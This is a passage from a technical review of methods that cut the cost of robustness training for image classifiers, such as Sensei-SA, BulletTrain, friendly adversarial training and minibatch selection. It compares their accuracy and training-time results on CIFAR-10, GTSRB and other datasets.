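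The patent application also describes a recheck in which the program generates a whole new set of variants and tests all of them. This takes as many forward passes as the search itself, since the search consists mostly of finding the highest loss among ten variants. A full recheck in every epoch would therefore save nothing. Saha and colleagues instead leave a point alone for k epochs after judging it robust, and suggest values of k including 0, 1, 2 and 5. In one of their examples, the program judges a point robust in epoch 2 and doesn't test it in epochs 3 to 5. With ten variants, this takes ten forward passes every four epochs, or 2.5 per epoch, compared with one per epoch for the single-variant recheck, but each full recheck covers more of the neighbourhood. In this version, the program also trains on the original image while it skips a point, rather than on the last variant it found.

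Counting passes gives an upper limit on the time that skipping can save. Each image takes two passes in ordinary training, twelve when the program searches it, and three, including the recheck, when the program skips the search. If forward and backward passes take equally long, Sensei should take six times as long as ordinary training, and a run that skipped every image would take 1.5 times as long. The actual saving depends on how many images the program skips. This number isn't set in advance, because the share of images it selects to search rises and falls during training with the number that fail the check.

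### All variants correct, or all losses small

Gao and colleagues tried two criteria for robustness. Write V for the set of variants tested, and λ for the loss threshold. The network counts as robust around the image x with label y if

$$\text{(classification)}\quad \hat y(x')=y\ \text{ for all }x'\in V$$

$$\text{(loss)}\quad \max_{x'\in V}L(\theta,x',y)<\lambda$$

Both criteria are defined over every realistic variant of the image, but in practice V holds only the few variants that the search has generated. The classification criterion can also be looser than the formula. In an example from the patent application, a point counts as robust if the network labels more than 85 of 100 variants correctly.

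With cross-entropy loss, λ = 0.001 requires the network to give the correct class a probability above 99.9% on every variant tested. Any point that passes this test also passes the classification test on the same variants, because a class with more than half the probability is always the prediction. The loss criterion therefore marks fewer points as robust and leads to more searching.

The experiments used five sets of images: German traffic signs (GTSRB), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10, digits (SVHN) and faces labelled by age and gender (IMDB). Gao and colleagues collected two to four existing network designs for each set, 15 in total, and ran every experiment five times. The table gives average robust accuracy, in per cent, under rotation, shift and shear. The figures for random variants are averages over individual networks.

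| Dataset | One random variant per epoch | Sensei-SA, classification | Sensei-SA, loss below 0.001 | Sensei, no skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 73.33 | 79.08 | 86.13 | 88.18 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 63.00 | 64.33 | 78.63 | 79.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.43 | 49.35 | 69.40 | 70.70 |
| IMDB | 71.55 | 63.00 | 81.09 | 81.75 |
| SVHN | 65.60 | 63.42 | 79.65 | 80.20 |

The classification criterion did worse on all five datasets, by 7 points on the traffic signs and by 20 on CIFAR-10. On three datasets, it also did worse than training on one random variant per epoch, which involves no search.

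Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to the loss criterion being more conservative. A test on ten variants can miss errors. If the network mislabels 5% of the variants in the allowed range, it will still classify all ten random ones correctly about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A genetic search should find errors more often than random draws do, but it isn't guaranteed to. A variant can also count as correct when its class scores barely above the next one, so a slightly larger rotation or a small change in the weights may flip the label. Requiring a very low loss on all ten variants provides some margin against both problems.

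When Sensei-SA wrongly marks an image as robust, the mistake also lasts, because the method rechecks only one variant of the image, and the network keeps training on that same variant. This probably explains how the method can fall behind random augmentation, which gives the network a new variant of each image in every epoch.

### How much time it saved

To measure training time, Gao and colleagues used the loss criterion with a threshold of 0.001 and ran everything on one machine with two graphics processors. They excluded the time spent transforming images, which the main processor did in parallel. Each cell in the first three columns of results gives robust accuracy as a percentage and training time in minutes, and the savings are calculated from those times.

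| Dataset | Worst-of-10 | Sensei | Sensei-SA | Time saved against Worst-of-10 | Time saved against Sensei |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 84.03 / 18.4 | 88.18 / 18.8 | 86.13 / 11.9 | 35% | 37% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 75.10 / 28.2 | 79.67 / 29.3 | 78.63 / 20.9 | 26% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.83 / 192 | 70.70 / 158 | 69.40 / 120 | 38% | 24% |
| IMDB | 76.90 / 946 | 81.75 / 962 | 81.09 / 952 | −1% | 1% |
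| SVHN | 75.70 / 58.8 | 80.20 / 58.9 | 79.65 / 51.5 | 12% | 13% |

Gao and colleagues report that Sensei-SA cuts training time by 25% on average compared with Worst-of-10, which already takes several times as long as ordinary training. Their percentages for each dataset (36%, 21%, 34%, −1% and 13%) differ a little from those in the table, possibly because they averaged over networks in a different order. The 25% presumably comes from counting each of the 15 networks once, which gives an average of 24.5%. Counting each dataset once gives 20.6%. The same two averages calculated from the training times in minutes are 26% and 22%.

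An average of percentages gives a 19-minute run as much weight as a 16-hour one. If the minutes are averages per network, training all 15 networks takes about 2,940 minutes with Worst-of-10 and about 2,600 with Sensei-SA, which is only 12% less. The two face networks account for almost two thirds of the total, and Sensei-SA saves no time on them.

Gao and colleagues explain that even people find it hard to judge age from a face, so very few points were robust enough to skip. Sensei-SA's robust accuracy was slightly higher on the faces than on the digits, but it saved 12% of the time on the digits and none on the faces. The loss criterion skips a training image only when the network is nearly certain of its label, and a network can label most test images correctly without being that certain. Skipping therefore saves the least time on data with ambiguous labels. In this experiment, that was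 the face dataset, which was also the largest and had by far the longest runs.

On CIFAR-10, skipping accounts for 38 of the 72 minutes saved over Worst-of-10. Sensei, without skipping, already took 34 minutes less than Worst-of-10, although both need the same number of passes, and Gao and colleagues don't explain why. Comparing against Sensei therefore isolates the effect of skipping more cleanly, and the average saving in that comparison is 24% over 15 networks.

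Sensei-SA's robust accuracy was 2.1 to 4.2 points higher than Worst-of-10's. Chance differences between runs can't explain this gap, because the effect sizes that Gao and colleagues report imply that results varied by only about 0.1 to 0.3 points over the five runs. But the lead comes from the genetic search, and skipping reduced it. Sensei-SA scored 0.6 to 1.3 points lower than Sensei on four datasets and 2.1 points lower on the traffic signs, where it also saved the largest share of time.

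### Choosing the threshold

Gao and colleagues tested how far skipping can go by training one network for each of three datasets with thresholds from 0 to 0.1. At a threshold of 0, no image counts as robust, so the method is the same as Sensei. Each cell gives robust accuracy in per cent, followed by training time as a multiple of ordinary training time.

| Threshold | Network for GTSRB | Network for CIFAR-10 | Network for Fashion-MNIST |
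|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.9 / 5.60 | 67.6 / 5.80 | 78.0 / 6.03 |
| 0.00001 | 86.9 / 3.25 | 66.6 / 4.76 | 78.3 / 5.78 |
| 0.0001 | 86.9 / 3.13 | 65.8 / 4.69 | 78.2 / 5.56 |
| 0.001 | 85.7 / 2.97 | 63.48 / 4.06 | 78.32 / 5.18 |
| 0.01 | 84.25 / 2.69 | 59.87 / 3.17 | 77.86 / 4.69 |
| 0.1 | 82.5 / 1.79 | 51.74 / 1.34 | 76.89 / 2.97 |

Without skipping, training took between 5.6 and 6.03 times as long as ordinary training, close to the factor of 6 expected from the number of passes. The number of passes also gives a rough estimate of the share of images selected, which Gao and colleagues don't report. By that estimate, at the usual threshold of 0.001, the program ran the search on about 36% of the images in an average epoch on the traffic signs, 60% on CIFAR-10 and 81% on Fashion-MNIST. Even with skipping, training took between three and five times as long as ordinary training.

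The threshold affects the three networks very differently. On the traffic signs, a threshold of 0.0001 cut the time by 44% without reducing accuracy. Many of those images seem so easy that the search was wasted on them. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy hardly changed until the threshold reached 0.1, by which point the time had halved.

On CIFAR-10, every threshold above zero lowered robust accuracy. Even the strictest, which requires a probability of more than 99.999%, lowered it by a percentage point. Raising the threshold to 0.1 cut the time from 5.8 to 1.34 and robust accuracy from 67.6% to 51.74%. That time is below the 1.5 estimated for a run that skips everything, so the program must have skipped nearly all the images nearly all the time. A threshold of 0.1 still requires a probability of more than 90% on every variant tested, so for this network, high confidence on a handful of variants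 was clearly a poor sign of robustness to the rest.

This CIFAR-10 network also lost more than average at a threshold of 0.001. It fell 4.1 points compared with no skipping, while the four CIFAR-10 networks in the main experiment fell 1.3 on average. Its 63.48% is below the 64.9% that Worst-of-10 reached with the same design. A user who chose 0.001 because it worked well on average could end up with a less robust network than the simpler method gives.

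Gao and colleagues separately tested saving time by generating fewer variants for every image. The following comparison shows the results of cutting the population of variants from ten to five for the same three network designs, with a threshold chosen on each dataset to show a useful saving.

| Dataset | Five variants instead of ten: time saved | Points lost | Skipping: threshold | Time saved | Points lost |
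|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 46% | 2.6 | 0.0001 | 44% | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 54% | 2.2 | 0.001 | 30% | 4.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53% | 1.9 | 0.1 | 51% | 1.1 |

Skipping is clearly better than a weaker search on every image for the traffic signs and slightly better for Fashion-MNIST, but it is worse on both measures for CIFAR-10. The measured savings from a smaller population are larger than expected from the number of passes, which falls by 42%, from twelve to seven. Even a 42% saving would exceed the 30% from skipping.

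The population and threshold experiments don't share a baseline, which matters most for Fashion-MNIST. With ten variants and no skipping, the Fashion-MNIST network scored 83.6% in the main results, 81.2% in the population experiment and 78.0% in the threshold experiment. The CIFAR-10 network scored 67.9%, 67.9% and 67.6%, so its comparison is more reliable. All of these choices also rely on test results from finished runs. Training several networks to find a good threshold would use up the time that skipping was meant to save, unless the same setting works for many later runs.

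### In industry and in later research

Fujitsu, where two of the Sensei paper's four authors worked and a third had been an intern, tried evolutionary augmentation on its own data in 2020. Yokoyama, Onoue and Kikuchi's *Towards Building Robust DNN Applications* used in-house images of graphical user interfaces for both image classification and object detection. A method based on a genetic algorithm made the classifier more robust than two random methods did. The researchers also interviewed the developers and concluded that augmentation should not slow training enough to delay development and should be easy to extend to other tasks.

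The study supports the genetic search on images very different from those in the public datasets, although it comes from a company that helped develop Sensei. Its first lesson is an argument for skipping, since the developers would object to a sixfold increase in training time, but it is not evidence that skipping works on such data. Fujitsu later obtained a US patent for the search, *Data augmentation in training deep neural network (DNN) based on genetic model*, in October 2022.

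Researchers who test neural networks have mostly focused on the search rather than the skipping. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes what appears to be Sensei as a genetic search for the variants on which a network performs worst, and does not mention saving time. In *Aster*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2023) classify Sensei as a fuzzer, a program that looks for failures by repeatedly altering test inputs. They treat it as a tool for assessing a network after training.

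They criticize Sensei and similar fuzzers for altering each image using only that image's own history. This doesn't account for training methods such as mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, so that what the network learns around one image depends on others. In their experiments, loss-based fuzzers found 166% more failures on networks trained this way when the fuzzers started from images altered to reflect these pairings. The search in Sensei-SA has the same limitation, though it would matter only to someone who combined Sensei-SA with mixup. Mixup on its own does little against natural variants; Gao and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 1.69% with it on CIFAR-10.

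Dai, Mo and colleagues, in *TWINFUZZ* (2026), take their definition of robust accuracy from Sensei and RobOT, but object that such methods often fail to protect against attacks they weren't designed for. This fairly describes Sensei's scope, since it trains against a stated list of transformations and isn't claimed to protect against pixel attacks. *TWINFUZZ* doesn't test this on Sensei. Its comparison covers RobOT and three methods guided by neuron coverage, all used to fine-tune networks that had already had some adversarial training.

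In their experiments, fine-tuning with the best coverage-guided method lowered average robust accuracy by about 6 points under two pixel attacks and raised it by about 6 under a third. In Sensei, coverage worked nearly as well as loss. The two results are compatible because Sensei uses coverage only to choose among rotations, shifts and shears that are all legitimate training images. Together, though, they suggest that loss is the safer guide for the search.

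Later methods also select images, but to improve accuracy on ordinary test data. *SelectAugment* (2023) trains a policy that first sets the share of each minibatch to augment and then decides image by image. It says earlier augmentation methods had not considered which images to augment, although Sensei-SA had made that choice three years before. *When Dynamic Data Selection Meets Data Augmentation* (2025) combines augmentation with selecting which images to train on, and reports halving the computation needed to train on ImageNet-1k, a much larger dataset than any that Gao and colleagues used. Neither method needs to determine whether a network is robust around a point, because leaving out an image by mistake only lowers average accuracy slightly. When Sensei-SA skips an image by mistake, the network is left vulnerable to the worst variants of that image.

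## How much attack effort should each training point get?

Sensei-SA gives each image either the whole search or a single recheck. PGD allows finer control because the training program can set the number of attack steps for each image. Hua and colleagues' BulletTrain gives ten steps to images near the decision boundary, up to two to images that seem robust, and none to images the network already gets wrong. Other methods start the attack on every image and stop it soon after the label flips, so robust images get the most steps. Both approaches kept robust accuracy close to that of full adversarial training, even though they give the most steps to different images.

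### Outliers, boundary examples and robust examples

BulletTrain sorts the training images into three groups according to how the current network classifies them:

- The network misclassifies an outlier even without an attack.
- It classifies a boundary example correctly as it stands but misclassifies it when attacked.
- It classifies a robust example correctly both with and without an attack.

The groups depend on the current weights, so an image can move between them during training, including from robust back to boundary.

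Hua and colleagues argue that attacks help most on boundary examples. The network classifies these images correctly until they are attacked, and training on the attacked versions moves the decision boundary away from them. The network already misclassifies outliers without an attack, and attacking them would only make them harder to classify. Robust examples stay on the right side of the boundary when attacked, so training on the attacked versions should change the network less.

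They tested this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with a four-layer network and a budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. Full adversarial training used seven steps on every image. In the other runs, one group got no steps, and the number for the other two varied from zero to seven. They used a separate ten-step attack to identify the groups in each minibatch. The table gives the best robust accuracy in each case, under a 100-step PGD attack with 20 restarts.

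| Group left unattacked | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (seven steps for every image) | 90.6% |
| Outliers | about 1 point higher |
| Robust examples | 89.2% |
| Boundary examples | under 40% |

Attacking the boundary examples was essential, because no tested combination of steps for the other two groups made up for leaving them out. The gain from sparing the outliers is less certain, because it is the difference between the best of many settings and a single baseline. Leaving out the robust examples lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, so Hua and colleagues concluded that a few steps on them might be worthwhile.

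This experiment couldn't save any time, because the ten-step attack that sorted the images took more computation than the seven-step attack it was meant to replace. A practical method has to predict the groups before attacking.

### Assigning steps in one minibatch

BulletTrain uses signed prediction variance to predict each image's category. It treats images with a negative value as outliers, the top fraction F_R of the minibatch as robust, and the rest as boundary examples.

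The program updates F_R after each minibatch. With a for the share of the minibatch that the network still labels correctly after the attacks, γ for the safety factor and p for the weight on the previous estimate, the update is

$$F_R\leftarrow p\,F_R+(1-p)\,\gamma\,a$$

F_R starts at zero, so at first every correctly classified image gets the full attack.

The following minibatch of ten images uses invented values. With ten classes, the variance can't exceed 0.09. Recent robust accuracy has been 50% and γ is 0.8, so F_R is 0.4 and the top four images count as robust. The last column shows how many steps a full attack would need to change the predicted label. The program doesn't have these counts in advance.

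| Image | Signed variance | Predicted group | Steps assigned | Steps needed to flip the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.088 | robust | 2 | never flips |
| 2 | +0.085 | robust | 2 | never flips |
| 3 | +0.081 | robust | 2 | never flips |
| 4 | +0.074 | robust | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | +0.066 | boundary | 10 | never flips |
| 6 | +0.049 | boundary | 10 | 3 |
| 7 | +0.031 | boundary | 10 | 2 |
| 8 | +0.012 | boundary | 10 | 1 |
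| 9 | −0.015 | outlier | 0 | already wrong |
| 10 | −0.060 | outlier | 0 | already wrong |

The attacks take 48 steps instead of 100. Adding one unit per image for the weight update brings the total to 58 units instead of 110, which makes training 1.9 times as fast. The ranking takes no extra pass if the training loss already uses the predictions for the unchanged images.

The program makes two mistakes in this minibatch. It runs ten attack steps on image 5, which was robust, and only two on image 4, which was vulnerable. If the two steps fail to flip image 4, the network still labels images 1 to 5 correctly after the attacks, so a is 0.5. With p = 0.9, F_R becomes 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5, which is 0.4 again. A ten-step attack on every image would have flipped image 4, giving a new F_R of 0.392.

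So a vulnerable image that the program wrongly counts as robust can raise the estimate of how many images are robust. The effect is strongest when images counted as robust get no attack steps, because they are then all counted as correct automatically. In one CIFAR-10 run of this kind, F_R averaged 0.55, which implies that the network labelled about 69% of the training images correctly after the attacks (0.55/0.8). The finished network's robust accuracy on test images was 52.1%. Networks usually do better on images they trained on, but the unattacked images probably account for part of the difference too.

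### Results with TRADES, MART and AugMix

Hua and colleagues added BulletTrain to three existing training methods. TRADES trains on the unchanged image and adds a penalty when the network's predictions for the unchanged and attacked versions differ. MART has a similar penalty but weights it more heavily for images where the network gives the correct class a low probability. AugMix is designed for ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur, and penalizes differences between the predictions for an image and two randomly altered copies.

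For TRADES and MART, the experiments used CIFAR-10, the large network WideResNet-34-10 and a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The original methods attacked every image with ten PGD steps of size 0.007. BulletTrain used the same attack on boundary examples, did not attack outliers, and used zero to two larger steps on robust examples. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

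| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary / robust / outlier shares | Calculated speed-up | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | | 1 | 1 |
| with BulletTrain, 2 steps on robust examples | 85.89% | 56.35% | 28 / 54 / 18% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| with BulletTrain, 0 steps on robust examples | 87.50% | 52.10% | 26 / 55 / 18% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| MART | 84.17% | 57.39% | | 1 | 1 |
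| with BulletTrain, 2 steps on robust examples | 86.60% | 58.74% | 30 / 43 / 26% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| with BulletTrain, 1 step on robust examples | 87.12% | 58.11% | 29 / 44 / 27% | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The calculated speed-up comes from the average share of images in each group. If N is the usual number of steps, and the subscripts B, R and O stand for boundary, robust and outlier, it is

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{N+1}{F_BN_B+F_RN_R+F_ON_O+1}$$

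The TRADES run with two steps on robust examples therefore took 0.28 × 10 + 0.54 × 2 + 1 = 4.88 units per image instead of 11. Training with TRADES alone took 44.78 hours, so the measured speed-up of 2.2 saved about a day. Hua and colleagues also give a headline speed-up of 2.2 for MART, but that figure is calculated. The measured speed-up was 1.9, or 2.1 with one step on robust examples.

For TRADES, those two steps raised robust accuracy from 52.10% to 56.35% and added about 1.1 units of computation per image. Giving no steps to robust examples reduced robust accuracy far more here than on MNIST, possibly because the groups were predicted and some images counted as robust were actually vulnerable. Varying the safety factor between 0.65 and 0.9 had little effect.

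MART's results also support not attacking outliers. MART gives extra weight to the penalty on misclassified images. BulletTrain doesn't attack these images, so their clean and adversarial versions are identical and the penalty is zero. Robust accuracy still rose by 1.35 points.

TRADES also had almost the same accuracy with and without BulletTrain under stronger attacks. With two steps on robust examples, accuracy under 100-step PGD with ten restarts was 54.32% with BulletTrain and 54.33% without it. Under 1,000-step PGD with five restarts, it was 54.41% with BulletTrain and 54.49% without it. All of these attacks are versions of PGD, so they might miss weaknesses that the other attacks in AutoAttack would find.

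AugMix has no attack steps to reduce, so BulletTrain makes altered copies only for boundary examples, about 35% of the images. This cut the average number of versions processed per image from 3 to 1 + 2 × 0.35 = 1.7. Training was 1.7 times faster on both CIFAR-10, where it fell from 1.82 to 1.08 hours, and CIFAR-100. Accuracy on corrupted test images stayed at 88.8% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 64.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-100. Removing the penalty for all images lowered accuracy much more, to 86.9% on CIFAR-10 and 60.2% on CIFAR-100.

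### Varying the steps or cutting them for everyone

A simpler way to save time is to use fewer steps on every image. Hua and colleagues combined TRADES with FAST, which trains with a single-step attack. With one step, robust accuracy fell to 4.48%. They then compared a multi-step version of FAST with BulletTrain, which used a safety factor of 0.75 and two steps on robust examples. Each cell after the step counts gives clean accuracy, robust accuracy and measured speed-up.

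| Steps on every image | FAST | Steps on boundary examples | BulletTrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.43% / 50.56% / 3.0 | 3 | 86.66% / 55.93% / 3.0 |
| 3 | 84.47% / 53.52% / 2.5 | 4 | 86.17% / 55.77% / 2.8 |
| 4 | 84.23% / 53.95% / 2.2 | 5 | 85.89% / 56.17% / 2.7 |
| 5 | 84.12% / 54.45% / 1.8 | 6 | 86.28% / 56.0% / 2.6 |

At the same speed-up of 3.0, BulletTrain's robust accuracy was more than 5 points higher. The table doesn't fully support Hua and colleagues' explanation that BulletTrain does better because it gives each image the number of steps it needs. When BulletTrain uses three steps on boundary examples, two on robust examples and none on outliers, no image gets more steps than it would in three-step FAST. BulletTrain still did 2.4 points better, so extra steps on boundary examples can't be the reason. Not attacking the outliers may have helped, or the two methods may differ in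 other ways, such as step size.

Robust accuracy also hardly changed when the number of attack steps on boundary examples rose from three to six. So boundary examples in CIFAR-10 seem to need an attack, but not necessarily one with many steps.

### Stopping when the label flips

Friendly adversarial training (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020, *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*) takes advantage of this by checking the network's prediction before each PGD step. Once the prediction is wrong, the attack takes τ more steps and stops. If the prediction stays correct, the attack runs for all K steps. Setting τ equal to K gives ordinary PGD.

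In the ten-image example, with τ = 0, the four robust images (1, 2, 3 and 5) get ten steps each. Images 4, 6, 7 and 8 get 6, 3, 2 and 1, and the outliers get none. The total is 52 steps, close to BulletTrain's 48, but most of the steps go to different images than BulletTrain's do.

| Group | Full adversarial training | BulletTrain | Early stopping, τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 10 | 0 | 0 |
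| Boundary examples | 10 | 10 | until the label flips |
| Robust examples | 10 | 0 to 2 | 10 |

The two methods treat the outliers the same way but divide the remaining steps in opposite ways. Early stopping also doesn't require predicting the groups, because the attack identifies them as it runs. Image 4 can't be mistaken for robust after only two steps.

Zhang and colleagues stop attacks early partly to save time. They also argue that a full attack can push an image far into another class's region, where examples of different classes mix and become hard to learn. Stopping early keeps the attacked image near the boundary between classes. Training also gets harder gradually, because flipping the predicted label takes more steps as the network becomes more robust. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) therefore groups the method with curriculum learning,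 which starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones.

This also means the time savings shrink during training. Zhang and colleagues counted the backward passes used to attack each image and found that the average rose over the epochs, with a small jump each time they lowered the learning rate. BulletTrain, by contrast, should need fewer steps as boundary examples become robust. If images 6 and 7 in the example become robust, early stopping takes 67 steps instead of 52. Six of the ten images are then robust, so BulletTrain's F_R would rise to about 0.48. With five images counted as robust, it would take 40 steps instead of 48.

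On CIFAR-10, friendly adversarial training reached 89.34% clean accuracy and 46.13% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, slightly above the 87.3% and 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues' network. Zhang and colleagues found that running more attack steps after the prediction flipped steadily lowered clean accuracy, while robust accuracy rose at first and levelled off at about two extra steps (τ = 2). *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) also found that stopping the attack early can raise clean accuracy while keeping robust accuracy comparable under PGD with only ten steps.

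*SAT* (Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner, 2020) uses a stopping rule that changes during training. The rule is based on the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class. This gap is −1 when the network is certain and right, 0 at the decision boundary, and 1 when it is certain and wrong. The attack stops when the gap exceeds a limit, which rises from 0 to 1 as training proceeds. Early in training, the attack therefore stops as soon as the network misclassifies the point, and by the end it runs for all its steps.

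Their results include AutoAttack, which makes them stronger evidence than PGD results alone. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and network | Full adversarial training | Stopping at a rising limit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet-20 | 80.67% / 45.19% | 83.99% / 44.54% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 86.18% / 49.72% | 86.84% / 50.75% |
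| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet-20 | 51.76% / 21.93% | 57.90% / 22.93% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 60.77% / 24.54% | 62.95% / 24.56% |

Clean accuracy rose in all four cases, and robust accuracy changed by at most about a point. The published algorithm saves no computation because it calculates a gradient for every image at every step, then discards the updates for images past the limit. A faster version would have to remove those images from the minibatch.

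Ye and colleagues object that early stopping may attack hard examples too weakly, which would limit the network's robustness. This applies more to friendly adversarial training with τ = 0, which Zhang and colleagues themselves found less robust than τ = 1, than to the method of Sitawarin and colleagues. That method ends with full attacks, and in the table only the smaller CIFAR-10 network lost any robust accuracy.

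### Why both approaches can work

The MNIST experiment shows the effect of not attacking boundary examples at all. Early stopping still attacks them until the network misclassifies them, and the network then trains on the resulting images. It skips only the later steps, which would make the error worse.

BulletTrain also still attacks robust examples in its better runs. It gives them only two steps, but each is 0.85 times the budget, so an attack that starts from the unchanged image can move a pixel value to the edge of the box. If the gradient keeps roughly the same direction across the box, as it probably does around many robust points, two large steps end up close to where ten small ones would.

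The results with TRADES are also similar. Both papers used WideResNet-34-10 and the same baseline figures, 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy. BulletTrain with two steps on robust examples reached 85.89% clean and 56.35% robust accuracy, and friendly adversarial training reached 86.60% clean and 55.98% robust. These differences are small enough that details of the two setups could explain them.

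### Evidence since 2025

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the permitted changes instead of the number of steps. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and left misclassified images unattacked. They then reduced the budget to 0.8/255 or zero, either for images close to the decision boundary or for all other correctly classified images. Reducing it for the images close to the boundary had almost no effect on robust accuracy, while reducing it for the others lowered robust accuracy significantly.

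The two studies define boundary examples differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the MNIST one. Wang and colleagues count only images that an attack can flip with a change of less than 0.8/255, a tenth of the budget. BulletTrain counts every image that an attack can flip within the full budget, so many of its boundary examples would fall outside Wang and colleagues' boundary group. The images nearest the boundary may therefore matter little, while those somewhat further away need a full-sized attack.

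That would favour early stopping, which uses only a step or two on the nearest images, while BulletTrain uses ten. But the experiment didn't test either method or separate the remaining boundary examples from the robust ones. Results from earlier methods that treat boundary examples differently are also inconclusive. In the CIFAR-100 figures that Wang and colleagues collected, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 17.54% for GAIRAT, which gives these examples more weight, and 18.40% for MMA training, which limits the changes to them. Plain adversarial training reached 25.02% in the group's own runs.

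With early stopping, attacks on robust images still run to the end. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in robustness tests, which can use 1,000 steps or more. On an ordinarily trained ImageNet network, a successful attack needed a median of three steps. Attacks on robust images often cycled through the same few points. Since PGD with a fixed step size always takes the same next step from the same point, a repeated point proves that the attack will never succeed, and the program can stop it without changing the result. This reduced steps by up to 96%.

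Training would benefit much less. With ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, an attack that starts from the unchanged image needs four steps to reach the edge of the box. Detecting a cycle could then save at most about half the steps, and only if all 3,072 pixel values repeated exactly.

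## Is attacking a fixed share of each minibatch enough?

Sensei-SA and BulletTrain let the amount of attacking vary with the state of the network. A simpler design fixes the share of images to attack in advance. The training program scores the images in each minibatch, picks, say, a quarter of them, and attacks only those. This needs no threshold, and the number of attacks per epoch is known from the start. The program also rescores each image every time it comes up, so an image skipped in one epoch may be attacked in the next. If the program chose 25% at random, an image would have only a 0.3% chance of going 20 epochs without an attack, but when it chooses by score, it can skip the same images every time.

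Three groups have published methods that select a fixed share of each minibatch to attack. Two report that attacking a quarter or less of the images makes a CIFAR-10 network more robust than attacking all of them does, but they disagree about which images to choose.

### Attacking everything, then choosing

Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training with informed data selection*, choose images only after attacking them. For each minibatch, the program does the following:

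1. It attacks every image with 20 steps of PGD.
2. It pools the attacked and unchanged versions, which doubles the size of the minibatch.
3. It runs the pool forward through the network and computes the cross-entropy loss of each version.
4. It keeps the share with the highest losses, usually half, and updates the weights on those alone.

The method therefore saves computation only on the weight update. If a forward pass takes half a unit, each image takes 20 units for the attack, 1 for running both versions forward, and 1 for running both backward. Keeping half the pool lowers the average from 22 units per image to 21.5. Both this count and the measured running time fell by about 2%. Full adversarial training on the attacked versions alone takes 21 units per image, so by this count informed data selection takes slightly more computation.

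It also discards images. The program keeps half the pool, so for every image selected in both versions, another is left out completely. An attack raises the loss, so an image's attacked version nearly always ranks above its unchanged one, and the unchanged version is rarely selected alone. Mendonça and colleagues observed that the selection was mostly attacked versions at first and included more unchanged ones after a few epochs, so more images were probably left out of each update as training went on.

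On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, keeping half the pool gave slightly higher clean accuracy than keeping all of it. Keeping half or more gave robust accuracy close to that of the whole pool. Smaller shares brought no further gain, and Mendonça and colleagues suggest that training with them would need more epochs. They also tried shrinking the share during training by multiplying it after each epoch by one minus the latest accuracy. Taken literally, this rule can never raise the share, and a steady accuracy of 50% would reduce it to below 1% within seven epochs.

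### Drawing images by margin or by gradient

Ye and colleagues choose first and attack afterwards, so their methods do save attack steps. In margin-based selection, the program computes the logit margin M of each unchanged image and gives the image a weight

$$w(x)=\frac{1}{|M(x)|+\epsilon_0}$$

where ε₀ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It then draws a quarter of the minibatch at random, with probabilities proportional to these weights.

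Suppose a minibatch has eight images with margins of 0.1, −0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 5 and −5. Their weights are 10, 5, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.2. The first image has a 52% chance of being drawn first, the second 26%, and the last four together about 6%. Because the rule uses the absolute value of the margin, the image with a margin of −5, which the network badly misclassifies, is as unlikely to be attacked as the one with a margin of 5. In this respect, the rule resembles BulletTrain, which doesn't attack misclassified images.

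The weights also fall steeply as the margin grows. An image with a margin of 0.1 is ten times as likely to be drawn as one with a margin of 1, although an attack may well change the network's prediction on both. In the networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, vulnerable images could have margins well above 1.

Gradient-matching selection looks for images that pull the weights in the same direction as the minibatch as a whole. For each unchanged image, the program computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the weights, and compares it with the average gradient ḡ of the minibatch:

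$$\mathrm{sim}(x)=\frac{\langle g(x),\bar g\rangle}{\|g(x)\|\,\|\bar g\|},\qquad w(x)=\max(\mathrm{sim}(x),0)$$

The similarity is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Images with negative similarity to the average gradient get a sampling weight of zero, so they are never selected. Computing the similarities requires a separate gradient for every image, whereas an ordinary weight update requires only the average.

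This rule doesn't measure how close an image is to the decision boundary. Images with the largest losses usually have the largest gradients, so their gradients dominate the average gradient and tend to resemble it. The rule may therefore favour images that the network already gets wrong.

Both methods choose at random for the first two epochs, because the scores of a barely trained network are unreliable.

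### Ranking by the reaction to an altered copy

Asante and colleagues' augmentation-guided training ranks images by a stability score, which compares each image with an altered copy. It attacks the 20% or 30% of the minibatch with the highest scores. It doesn't use a weighted draw, so an image just below the cut-off isn't attacked. It uses the copies only for scoring, then attacks the originals of the chosen images and trains on the rest unchanged.

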